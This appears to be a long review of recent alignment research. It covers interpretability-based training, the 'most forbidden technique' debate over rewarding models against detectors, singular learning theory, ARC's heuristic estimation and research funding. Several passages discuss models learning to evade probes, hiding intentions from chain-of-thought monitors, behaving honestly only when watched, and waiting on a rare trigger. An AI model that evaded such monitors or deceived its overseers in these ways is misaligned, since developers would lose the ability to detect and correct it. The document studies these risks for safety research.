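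In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had descriptions that passed reliably on text the describing model had not seen. The figure was 9.6% for a sparse model of Drori's, and 1.5% and 0.4% for two ordinary models. This supports the claim that sparse training makes networks more readable, and it doesn't depend on the search that Drori criticised. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description, and describing when a weight matters doesn't explain what it contributes.

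A less demanding kind of sparsity may be enough for some purposes. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, kept the weights dense but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to guess which new passages would activate that neuron. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for random guessing.

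This model has only five layers and was trained on children's stories. It is meant for testing interpretability tools, because the features they should find are known. A sparse autoencoder's directions had an average similarity of 0.47 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.71.

### Choosing what a network learns

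Goodfire's method, *intentional design*, keeps the ordinary network and changes what it learns. For example, when a model trains on arithmetic written in a pirate's voice, Goodfire wants developers to be able to make it learn the arithmetic but not the voice.

To do this, they first have to see what an update would change. Let $g_t$ be the change in the network's activity at token $t$ that would reduce its prediction error fastest. A sparse autoencoder supplies a list of features, each with a direction $d_i$, a label in plain English, and a strength $f_i(t)$ at each token. Over a text of $T$ tokens, the update's effect on feature $i$ is roughly

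$$s_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(t)\,(d_i \cdot g_t).$$

In an invented example with one token, the direction for arithmetic is $(1, 0)$ with strength 2, and the direction for pirate speech is $(0, 1)$ with strength 3. If $g_t$ is $(0.2, 0.4)$, the scores are 0.4 for arithmetic and 1.2 for pirate speech, so most of this update would teach the model to talk like a pirate.

Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate direction from the update, which leaves $(0.2, 0)$, does not work. The training text is still full of "arr" and "ye", so the model still makes fewer errors if it learns to predict them. A real network has thousands of other directions, and training instead strengthens those that also make these words a little more likely. The model eventually talks like a pirate anyway, and the feature labelled "pirate speech" no longer detects it.

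Goodfire's principle is therefore not to fight the training procedure. For example, in preventative steering, a method it cites as an inspiration, developers add a pirate steering vector to the network's activity during training. The vector already makes pirate words more likely, so training puts little pressure on the weights to produce them, but the network still has to learn the arithmetic. Developers remove the vector after training. Another inspiration, patterning, works through the choice of training data.

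Goodfire admits that pirate speech is a toy problem. A developer who noticed it could rewrite the solutions in plain English. The method would be more useful when training teaches a model something nobody expects. For example, researchers led by Owain Evans found that training a model to write insecure code also made it hostile in conversations unrelated to programming. Goodfire imagines a language model that reads the labels on every update and uses a written constitution to decide what the network should keep. Anthropic's method of training from written principles also uses a model as a judge, but that model judges answers rather than what the network learns from them.

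That would require much better labels. A sparse autoencoder leaves part of a network's activity unexplained, and an unwanted lesson could be in that part. Labels may also become wrong as the network changes during training, which Goodfire considers perhaps its hardest problem. The company says its current techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviour.

### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's main published test is less ambitious than this plan, since it uses interpretability to reward a model, not to filter individual updates. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They used the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The model wrote long answers to questions on subjects such as law and biology, making about 64 checkable claims per answer.

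Checking every claim with a web search is expensive, so the researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a sample of answers. They then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's internal activity. One probe finds the claims in an answer and another estimates how likely each is to be false. When that likelihood is high, the system shows Gemma the claim and prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common.

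During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads what the new model has written, and the scoring probes read the copy's internal activity. The new model can therefore improve its score only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own internal activity. The reward also depends on whether the text is legible and on topic, so strange text that happens to score well on the probe should get little reward.

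The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The table shows what this means for every 100 false claims the original model would have made.

| What happens to the false claims | Number | Needs probes after training? |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model no longer makes them | 10 | No |
| The model avoids them after seeing its earlier corrections in the same answer | 35 | Yes |
| The model makes them, then corrects or retracts them | 13 | Yes |
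| They remain | 42 | – |

Most of the benefit comes from a detector that keeps running when people use the model. The original Gemma, with no new training, achieved a reduction of about 31% when given the same detector and allowed to correct itself. Training added to this but only slightly changed what the model writes on its own, so the 58% figure alone could easily mislead readers.

The cost savings are more impressive. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,818, while the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. When the system chose among 256 corrections, the probes' choices also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than the ones Gemma rated highest when asked. Gemma's internal activity evidently held information about accuracy that its stated ratings didn't reflect.

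Prasad and colleagues looked for shortcuts the model might have learned. It made as many claims as before, so it had not simply become vague. In 50.9% of comparisons, Gemini rated its answers above the original model's, close to a tie. Its scores on ten standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on one test of general knowledge. But Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final results, so the model could have learned to repeat Gemini's mistakes. The researchers checked many of the verdicts by hand to guard against this.

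The experiment is a step towards deliberate design, but it doesn't meet Olah's definition. The researchers chose a behaviour and used the network's own activity to teach it. They write that the mechanisms behind the change remain "elusive", so they still had to test the finished model to find out whether the training had worked.

### Whether training spoils the test

Critics of Goodfire object that developers need interpretability for auditing. If developers reward a model for scoring well on a detector, it may learn to behave better, or it may learn to behave just as badly in a way the detector misses, and it will score well either way. Some people in AI safety call rewarding models this way "the most forbidden technique".

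An invented example shows why the technique could do harm even if it partly works. Suppose 20% of the models a company trains are deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of those and never flags an honest one. If the company discards every model that fails, about 2.4% of the models that pass are deceptive. Now suppose the company trains its models against the detector. Half of those that would have been deceptive become honest, and the other half learn to evade it, so 10% of the models are deceptive and every model passes. Training has halved the number of deceptive models, but a model that passes is about four times as likely to be deceptive.

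Developers already accept a similar argument about the reasoning that models write out before they answer. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommended in September 2026 that automated graders not see this reasoning, so that models don't learn to hide their intentions from people who monitor it. This rule is easy to break, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concerns recent OpenAI models whose graders saw some of the reasoning by mistake.

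Detectors that read internal activity are also worth protecting. OpenAI uses them to monitor its training runs and alert staff to possible misconduct, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

Goodfire answers partly with experiments, and agrees that simple versions of the technique fail. If a developer adds a linear probe's score to the loss, the fastest way to lower the score is to shift the network's activity against the direction the probe measures, and the training procedure can calculate that shift exactly. The network can make the shift and still carry the same information in another direction. In the hallucination experiment, by contrast, training used only information about which responses had scored well, and the probe ran on a different network from the one being trained.

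After training, Prasad and colleagues tested the scoring probes on the new model's own activity, and the probes identified good corrections as reliably as before. The researchers conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes, but say this might change with more training.

Goodfire also proposes using different tools for training and for testing. A training tool runs constantly, so it has to use little compute. Developers test a finished model only once before release, so they can use slower methods, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating a network. However, the tools may fail together, because the most successful ones so far all rely on the assumption that a network stores its concepts as directions in its activity. If a model learned to store something differently, all of these tools could miss it. Goodfire acknowledges this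 problem and says its solutions are still hypothetical.

### Nanda's case for finding out

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended this line of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He doesn't know whether developers should use the technique on frontier models, but he thinks it would be a mistake not to find out, because some goals may be much easier to specify using the model's internals. For example, a developer may want to reward a model for being honest, but not for being honest only because it has recognised a test, and the two look the same in the model's outputs.

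He also points out that all training optimizes an imperfect measure of what developers want. RLHF, for example, optimizes people's approval of a model's answers, and few safety researchers consider it forbidden. Someone discussing his essay noted that an ordinary reward model is much like a probe, since it computes a score from the activity in a network's last layer. Developers have used such models for years without obviously ruining interpretability.

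One commenter replied that developers who train on behaviour still have other things to check. They can read the model's reasoning and, if that becomes unreliable, look at its internal activity. Once they have trained on the activity too, they have nothing left to check. Nanda answered that "internal activity" covers many tools, and that spoiling one may leave others intact. He added that nobody has yet shown interpretability to be a dependable test, and that he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

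Nanda is especially wary of retraining the probe every hundred steps or so. Developers might do this so that a model that had learned to evade the old probe would have to deal with a new one, but he thinks many rounds of retraining would favour a model that no probe can read. If the probe is frozen, he thinks developers could probably still read the model by training a new probe afterwards. He is more hopeful about methods that help a model choose between two lessons that fit the data equally well, because the model then loses little by learning the one its developers want.

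Many of the disagreements are about facts that experiments could settle. One participant expected that using a probe only as a reward would do more damage than adding its score to the loss, since the model might learn to evade probes in general. Nanda had the opposite intuition and said researchers should test it.

The critics also worry that companies won't wait for the results. The same commenter expected developers to adopt any technique that seemed to stop reward hacking unless someone had already proved it made models harder to interpret. Nanda thought this unlikely to happen soon because frontier training systems are so hard to modify. Another participant said he could add a probe to the reward in a few days, and Nanda conceded this version would be easier than the others.

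Some critics also suspected that Goodfire would make its money by helping frontier developers train on internal activity, but Nanda doubted this. Goodfire began working with OpenAI in November 2026, but as an assessor. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four outside organisations to examine its models, with a focus on monitoring and debugging training runs.

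The hallucination result is good evidence that training on a probe doesn't always stop the probe from working, and Nanda is right that researchers should investigate further. It is much weaker evidence about deception. Gemini could check Gemma's claims by searching the web, so the researchers could tell whether Gemma had become more accurate or had only learned to score well on the probe. Nobody has a comparable way to check a model's hidden intentions. Researchers could come closer to such a check by training a known hidden goal into a model, as Anthropic did in its auditing game. They would then reward the model for satisfying one detector and ask auditors with different tools to find the goal.

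## Mathematics for trained networks, 2021 to 2026

Goodfire could influence what a network learned but couldn't calculate the result in advance. A mathematical theory of training might make that possible. MIRI's theorists had mostly studied ideal agents, and critics doubted that their results would carry over to neural networks. Since about 2021, more theorists have started from existing networks. Many settings of a network's weights can fit the training data, and these theorists want to know which one training will produce and what the trained network would do on inputs nobody has tried.

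### Why training might prefer one solution to another

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory* in the 2000s, using algebraic geometry. A model is singular if many settings of its weights produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are singular, whereas much of classical statistics assumes that only one setting is right.

Suppose a network has only two weights, $u$ and $v$, and its predictions depend only on their sum. If the best sum is zero, the extra loss from any other setting might be $(u+v)^2$. The settings with an extra loss below some small $\epsilon$ form a strip whose area is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. If each weight mattered separately and the extra loss were $u^2+v^2$, these settings would form a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ becomes 100 times smaller, the strip's area shrinks by a factor of 10 and the disc's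 by a factor of 100.

In general, the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*. The coefficient is ½ for the strip, 1 for the disc, and $d/2$ for a model with $d$ weights that all matter separately. A low $\lambda$ means the weights can change in many ways without making the predictions worse.

Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning, in which every setting starts with some probability and then gains or loses according to how well it predicts the $n$ training examples. A setting with average loss $L$ has a final probability proportional to $e^{-nL}$ times its starting probability. Near a good solution, only the settings within about $1/n$ of its loss keep much probability, and they take up a share of the space proportional to $(1/n)^{\lambda}$. The solution and its neighbours therefore end up with a total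 probability proportional to $e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this is the *free energy*,

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n,$$

and the solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

In an invented example, solution A is simple but slightly inaccurate, with $L = 0.11$ and $\lambda = 5$. Solution B predicts better but needs much more precise weights, with $L = 0.10$ and $\lambda = 50$.

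| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 145 | 445 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,146 | 1,461 | A |
| 48,600 | 5,400 | 5,400 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 11,058 | 10,576 | B |

B overtakes A when $0.01\,n = 45 \log n$, at about 48,600 examples. The change is abrupt, and with 1,000 more examples B is nearly 9,000 times as probable as A. A network that seems to have settled on one way of doing a task could therefore switch to another as its training data grows.

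For alignment, the most interesting case is two solutions with the same loss, such as a model that is honest and a model that is honest only when someone might be checking. The loss terms then cancel, and the solution with the lower $\lambda$ is more probable by a factor of $n$ raised to the difference in $\lambda$. With a million examples, a difference of 0.5 makes it 1,000 times as probable. The simpler solution may not be the honest one.

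Developers train networks by starting from random weights and adjusting them, using the slope of the loss to reduce it, rather than in this Bayesian way. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) treat the match between the two methods as an unproven hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support.

### Measuring learning coefficients

Daniel Murfet left a tenured position in pure mathematics to apply singular learning theory to alignment at Timaeus, a nonprofit launched in October 2023. At first Timaeus was unsure whether anyone could estimate the theory's main quantities for large networks, or whether the theory's predictions held for realistic networks.

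Exact learning coefficients are hard to derive. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives formulas for them in shallow networks of one simple type, but *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that each model generally needs its own analysis. Timaeus therefore uses an estimate:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(E[L(w)] - L(w^*)\bigr).$$

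Here $w^*$ denotes the trained weights. A program nudges them at random many times, favouring settings that have a low loss and stay close to $w^*$. $E[L(w)]$ is the average loss over these settings, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the program favours low loss. If the weights can change a lot without raising the loss much, the estimate is low.

In small transformers, changes in this estimate mark the stages of learning, and a version for single components can distinguish attention heads with different roles. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled the techniques to models with billions of weights and that this had settled its main doubts about whether they were practical. Researchers have since applied related methods to a reward model with 9 billion weights.

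An outside test in November 2026, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), gave less reassuring results for Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights and 154 saved copies from different points in its training. They found that the standard method changed each weight by several times its own size. This altered the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the original network. When they kept the weights close enough to their original values to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the assumptions they had put in.

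Ji and colleagues then designed a method that stays within the range where predictions don't change. They had already removed components from Pythia and observed the effect to find a circuit it uses to match brackets. This let them check whether a component's weights become more tightly constrained when the component starts to matter. The correlation was 0.51, but most of it came from a trend shared by the whole model, and it was based on curvature, an older and simpler measure of how steeply the loss rises. A measure closer to the learning coefficient did capture information about particular components, but it did not detect the later growth of a component already in the circuit.

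This is some evidence that the geometry of a network's loss reflects what its parts do. It doesn't yet show that developers could use learning coefficients to find out when a large model acquires a particular ability.

### Choosing data to get the solution you want

Interpretability researchers start with a trained network and work out what it learned. Wang and Murfet propose starting instead with what a network should learn and working out which training data would produce it. Goodfire cites this approach, called patterning, as an inspiration.

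They first measure *susceptibilities*. In the simplest version, a solution's susceptibility to a training example is the rate at which its learning coefficient changes if the example gets more weight in training. If $\chi$ is the table of susceptibilities and $h$ is a list of small changes to the weight of each example, then

$$\Delta\lambda = \chi h, \qquad h = \chi^{+}\,\Delta\lambda_{\text{wanted}},$$

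where $\chi^{+}$, the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$, gives the smallest change to the data that has the desired effect.

In an invented example, adding one unit of type 1 data raises the coefficient of solution P by 3 and that of solution Q by 1, while adding one unit of type 2 data raises P's by 1 and Q's by 3. A developer who prefers P wants to lower its coefficient by 1 and raise Q's by 1. The developer can do this by removing half a unit of type 1 data and adding half a unit of type 2.

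Wang and Murfet tested the idea on small transformers that classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. They excluded from the training data every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, such as "))((". A network can therefore classify the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by counting each type of parenthesis. Testing it on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned, because a network that counts will accept them.

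Of 100 networks trained on the original data, most learned to count, and average accuracy on the excluded strings was 31%. The researchers then added strings such as "(())))", which are correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing parentheses. Both rules reject these strings, so they provide no direct evidence for either. But the researchers had found from the susceptibilities that such strings raise the learning coefficient of the nesting solution. All 100 new networks learned to count, and average accuracy on the excluded strings fell to 0.4%. Someone choosing data by hand might well have expected these near misses to teach nesting instead.

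A second set of added strings raised the average to about 50%, as Wang and Murfet intended. They had predicted that this would happen because the counting solution's coefficient would rise, but both coefficients fell, and the nesting solution's fell further. They suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for a formula that holds only for very small changes.

They also worked with a language model of 3 million weights. When they trained new models with no weight on the tokens most closely linked to its induction heads, the components that continue a repeated pattern, the models developed almost none. When they gave those tokens four times the usual weight, the heads formed earlier, and models often had three rather than one or two. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because the tokens they used it to pick out mostly belonged to repeated phrases, and someone who already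 knew what induction heads do could have chosen those by hand.

The parentheses result is impressive for such a small experiment, since the researchers controlled which of two rules a network learned without showing it any case where the rules differ. Developers would like the same control over whether a model learns to be honest. But the researchers found the useful strings by studying 30 networks that had already learned one rule or the other, so a developer would need models with and without the unwanted goal. Susceptibilities also take a lot of computation, and nobody has connected them to a safety property of a large model.

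### Estimating behaviour without running the network

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, after he left OpenAI. ARC tries to predict a network's behaviour from its weights. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) introduced ARC's main idea, the *heuristic argument*, as an alternative to interpretability and formal verification that might be easier than either. To make a heuristic argument, one estimates a quantity by presuming that its parts are unrelated unless someone has found a connection. Unlike a proof's conclusion, the estimate can change when someone finds a new connection.

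In a hypothetical example, a model causes a disaster only if three patterns appear in its internal activity together, and each appears for one input in 1,000. If the patterns occur independently, the chance of disaster is one in a billion. If someone then notices that the first two always appear together, the estimate rises to one in a million. Nobody could distinguish these two probabilities by testing the model on a few thousand inputs.

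*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes how this would work for a real network $M$. Developers train a second network, $C$, that outputs 1 if it detects a catastrophic action and 0 otherwise. They then estimate the average of $C(M(x))$ over all likely inputs $x$, using explanations of how both networks work.

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, set out in *Competing with sampling*. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that if people can estimate something by running a system on random inputs, they can estimate it at least as well from the system's structure. ARC calls estimates made from structure *mechanistic*. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC says that people making mechanistic estimates should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles what they have seen.

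In his example, each whole number up to about a billion scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 100 random numbers and finds 60 scores of +1 and 40 of −1, the usual estimate is 0.2. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the two scores are equally common and that each number's score is independent of the others. The 100 results then change the expected scores of only those 100 numbers, so the estimate is 20 divided by a billion. This is much closer to the truth, but it would be badly wrong if the presumption were false. ARC is betting that whenever such a presumption fails, someone can find the reason and correct the estimate.

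The rule matters for alignment because a deceptive model is precisely one whose unseen behaviour differs from what its developers have observed.

### ARC's result for random networks

ARC's best result so far is for untrained networks with random weights. The task in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) is to estimate the average output of a simple layered network over random inputs without running the network.

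For example, suppose a neuron receives $z = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ and outputs $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. If the two inputs are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then $z$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. The neuron's average output is therefore $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2. ARC's algorithm does this calculation for a whole layer at a time and passes the results to the next layer. After the first layer, the activity no longer follows an exact bell curve, so the algorithm also tracks the most important deviations from one.

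ARC proved that for networks of a given depth, its algorithm is more efficient than sampling if the network is wide enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. Running a network 10,000 times reveals almost nothing about an event with a one-in-a-million chance, but with a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the correct probability. In practice, the algorithm often takes longer than sampling because ARC hasn't optimised the code for real hardware.

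Developers could also train a network to improve its estimated behaviour, instead of its behaviour on examples. Ordinary training can't teach a model to avoid a disaster that never happens in its training data, but an estimate might show how one could happen. ARC showed that this is possible for a small network, but it didn't outperform ordinary training.

None of this works yet for trained networks, though there has been some progress on those with two layers. Training creates patterns that the algorithm would wrongly assume are absent. ARC hopes to record these patterns as they form, partly because cryptographers believe that a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could figure out how it works. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". Meanwhile, ARC is offering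 at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms for random networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

### Christiano's bet and its critics

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he gave a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He still thinks his 2016 essay on prosaic alignment described the AI of 2026 well, but says he underrated scientific understanding in it. He considers ARC the most promising single backup if prosaic methods fail.

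His plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every surprising thing a computation does has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than producing the behaviour, so that something like ordinary training could find it. He puts the probability of this below 50%. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

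David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, has described several obstacles to the plan. One is that language models learn many facts that have no deeper explanation, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". An explanation of the model has to take such facts as given, but it would be useless if it also took the model's good behaviour as given. One reply in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that a training procedure could learn which facts to accept, much as ordinary training already does, but nobody has built such a procedure.

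A deceptive model might also wait for an extremely rare signal, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor today. An accurate estimate of the danger would then be close to zero until someone produced the signal. This example comes from *ARC's research agenda*, a mathematician's draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected. According to the draft, Matolcsi puts the chance of the whole plan working near zero, while ARC's researchers usually give its ambitious version a 10–20% chance.

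### Natural latents and the learning-theoretic agenda

Two other programmes would help a designer in different ways. John Wentworth, who wanted exact definitions of goals and values, has worked with David Lorell on *natural latents*. A natural latent is a hidden quantity that explains everything two sets of observations have in common, and that anyone could work out from either set alone. For example, if someone flips a bent coin 2,000 times, the coin's bias is very nearly a natural latent for the first and second thousand flips. Once you know the bias, the first thousand tell you nothing more about the second, and either thousand is enough to estimate it. In symbols, $\Lambda$ is an exact natural latent of $X$ and $Y$ if

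$$I(X;Y \mid \Lambda) = 0, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X) = H(\Lambda \mid Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the information that $X$ and $Y$ still share once $\Lambda$ is known, and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about $\Lambda$.

Now suppose an AI makes the same predictions as a person but uses another quantity, $M$, to explain what $X$ and $Y$ have in common, so that $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $M$. The value of $\Lambda$ worked out from $X$ and the value worked out from $Y$ must then also be independent given $M$. Since these two values are always equal, $M$ must determine $\Lambda$. The person's concept must therefore be recoverable from the AI's, however strange the AI's way of thinking is.

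With a practical version of this theorem, a designer could look for a human concept inside a network and know that it was there. That would address Soares's worry that a capable AI will think in concepts people can't read. But the theorem covers only concepts that meet both conditions, and nobody knows whether human values do.

Vanessa Kosoy's *learning-theoretic agenda* is about what a learning system can guarantee. Its basic measure is *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent earns over $T$ steps and the reward it could have earned if it had known its environment from the start:

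$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{\pi} E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Bigr] - E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Bigr],$$

where $\pi$ is any possible way of acting and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the agent eventually does nearly as well as the best policy.

This is impossible if some mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent must choose between two identical doors, one leading to a reward every day and the other to nothing for ever. Without help, it has a 50% chance of never recovering. Kosoy has proposed letting the agent hand over to a human adviser when it doesn't know whether an action is safe, and proving that it will need the adviser less and less. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to extend such guarantees to worlds too complicated for the agent to model exactly.

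A designer could then choose a training method because a theorem limits how badly the resulting agent can serve its user, but no such theorem exists for large neural networks. Kosoy's agenda is therefore closer to MIRI's earlier work than to Timaeus's measurements, although it deals with agents that learn.

### Whether mathematics can keep up

Supporters of mathematical safety research argue that short timelines have led people to give up on it too quickly. Governments might slow AI down, and existing methods might work well enough on the first human-level systems to give theorists another decade or two before much stronger ones arrive. Experimenters have also taken problems from theory, such as resistance to shutdown, which MIRI analysed in 2015 and researchers now test for in real models. And mathematical research takes few people away from other safety work, since good mathematicians aren't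 necessarily good machine learning engineers.

The most serious objection is that engineers change their methods faster than mathematicians can find and prove the right theorems. Mathematicians also tend to drift towards questions that mathematics can answer, which may not be the ones developers need answered. Patient mathematical work has succeeded many times in physics, but trained networks may be less orderly than nature.

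Some theories depend more than others on the type of network. Learning coefficients are defined for any singular model, so a new type of network wouldn't make them obsolete. ARC's algorithm was designed for one simple type and would need substantial new work to handle transformers. Winer sees this as an advantage because ARC can give each type of network to a different group of academics. But even many such results might not be enough to understand GPT-6 Astra.

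A theory of how networks learn could also help people build more capable ones. Some supporters reply that AI companies neglect the work because it is so slow and academic. That is reassuring only while the theory remains impractical. If patterning worked on large models, developers could use it to teach programming faster as well as honesty. So far, the danger and the benefit are about equally hypothetical.

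### New money for theory

Funding has grown quickly since 2025. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, with £15 million. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight research in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

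By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so at most about one in 13 succeeded. The projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One grant went to LawZero and another to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training procedure whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large networks, theorists would no longer have to hope that training roughly meets the assumptions behind their formulas.

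In June 2026 several of the people behind the fund joined researchers from Timaeus to start a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*), since renamed Resolution. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), although $52 million of that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution plans to combine several kinds of theory. For example, singular learning theory might show when to intervene during training, and debate between AI systems might show what to aim for.

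Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to rely heavily on AI systems to speed up the research. Its founders acknowledge that none of the existing theory nonprofits has yet changed how companies train frontier models, and that all of their own bets could fail.

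## The dispute over whether a safer method can displace a stronger one, 2025 to 2026

Even a complete theory of training would change little if no major developer used the resulting methods. RLHF spread quickly, but it made products better and left the expensive first stage of training unchanged. In April 2025 several alignment researchers debated a harder case, in which developers would have to give up a method that works well for one that is safer and perhaps somewhat weaker.

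### Demski's proposal and Greenblatt's doubt

The argument began after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within about two years. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, listened to the interview and posted a short list of priorities.

A safer kind of AI that the leading companies could switch to ranked highest. A company that sees signs of misalignment today has to play them down or halt work on its main product, and Demski thought a ready alternative would make those signs easier to act on. The alternative might be a small change to current training, a working system built on infra-Bayesianism, or something nobody has invented yet. Researchers could show its value by building a system that does better on several existing demonstrations of unsafe AI behaviour, without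 tuning it to those tests.

Demski also wanted to make AI less like an agent. Developers would stop directly reinforcing long chains of actions and stop presenting a model as a separate character. He compared a robot arm that sits across the table and spoon-feeds a disabled person with one that the person wears as a prosthesis. He wanted AI to work like the prosthesis, as a "super-autocomplete" that gets a person's own thoughts onto the screen.

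Ryan Greenblatt replied to Demski that it seemed "really hard to make this competitive enough", and that his other hopes were more likely to work. Although he didn't assume that powerful AI would come from a simple extension of current methods, he doubted that anyone could steer the field towards something both quite different and safer. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another alignment researcher, agreed with Greenblatt and asked for a single historical case of people doing this with any technology. He then wrote a post extending the doubt to technology in general.

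By 9 April the thread had led to another post, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025), which argued that unfinished theories are worth working on because AI systems may be able to finish them. Demski thought this was less relevant to his own proposal, because having an alternative almost ready is very different from having an idea that an AI could elaborate.

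Gietelink Oldenziel's general argument is about technologies that harm the public but give their users a large advantage. He thinks that reducing the harm, adding safeguards, or restricting the technology has a much better record than developing a fundamentally different technology that does the same job slightly less well without the harm. In his view, people overestimate their influence over technology, and hoping for a clean replacement distracts them from duller measures. He set aside cases where the harmless technology was also cheaper, such as plastic billiard balls, which saved elephants mostly because ivory was so expensive.

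One participant gave the example of early chemists, who knew only one or two explosives and put up with the accidents until advances in chemistry led to explosives that were both stable and powerful. Another reply was that governments often make products safer and less competitive, so asking whether companies would switch voluntarily isn't enough. Some people agreed with Demski's aims but thought there was no time. One gave a probability above 80% that language models with some additions would lead to AGI within about five years, and concluded that a new method would need a slowdown first. Vanessa Kosoy thought that nothing would make much difference within two years, but that people probably had more than fifteen.

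### How an inferior technology keeps its lead

Economists have studied how a technology can win a market without being the best available. The standard model comes from W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In it, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience and other firms make parts and train staff for it.

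Suppose a buyer likes B better than A by a margin $m$, and each earlier adopter of a technology makes it more valuable by $s$. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ people have already adopted A and B, the buyer still chooses A when

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{m}{s}.$$

If $m$ is 10 and $s$ is 0.5, even people who prefer B choose A once A leads by more than 20, so from then on the lead can only grow.

Now suppose that half the buyers prefer A by 10, half prefer B by 10, and they arrive in random order. Each technology has an equal chance of taking the whole market, which happens after about 440 buyers on average. If B's supporters arrange for ten people to adopt it at the start, its chance rises to about 74%. When A already leads by 60, ten more adopters of B make no difference. A government could still pay people to choose B, but the subsidy needed rises with A's lead. For a buyer who prefers B, it has to exceed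 40 when A leads by 100, and 490 when A leads by 1,000. In practice, the gains from adoption usually level off as a technology matures, so the subsidy doesn't rise indefinitely.

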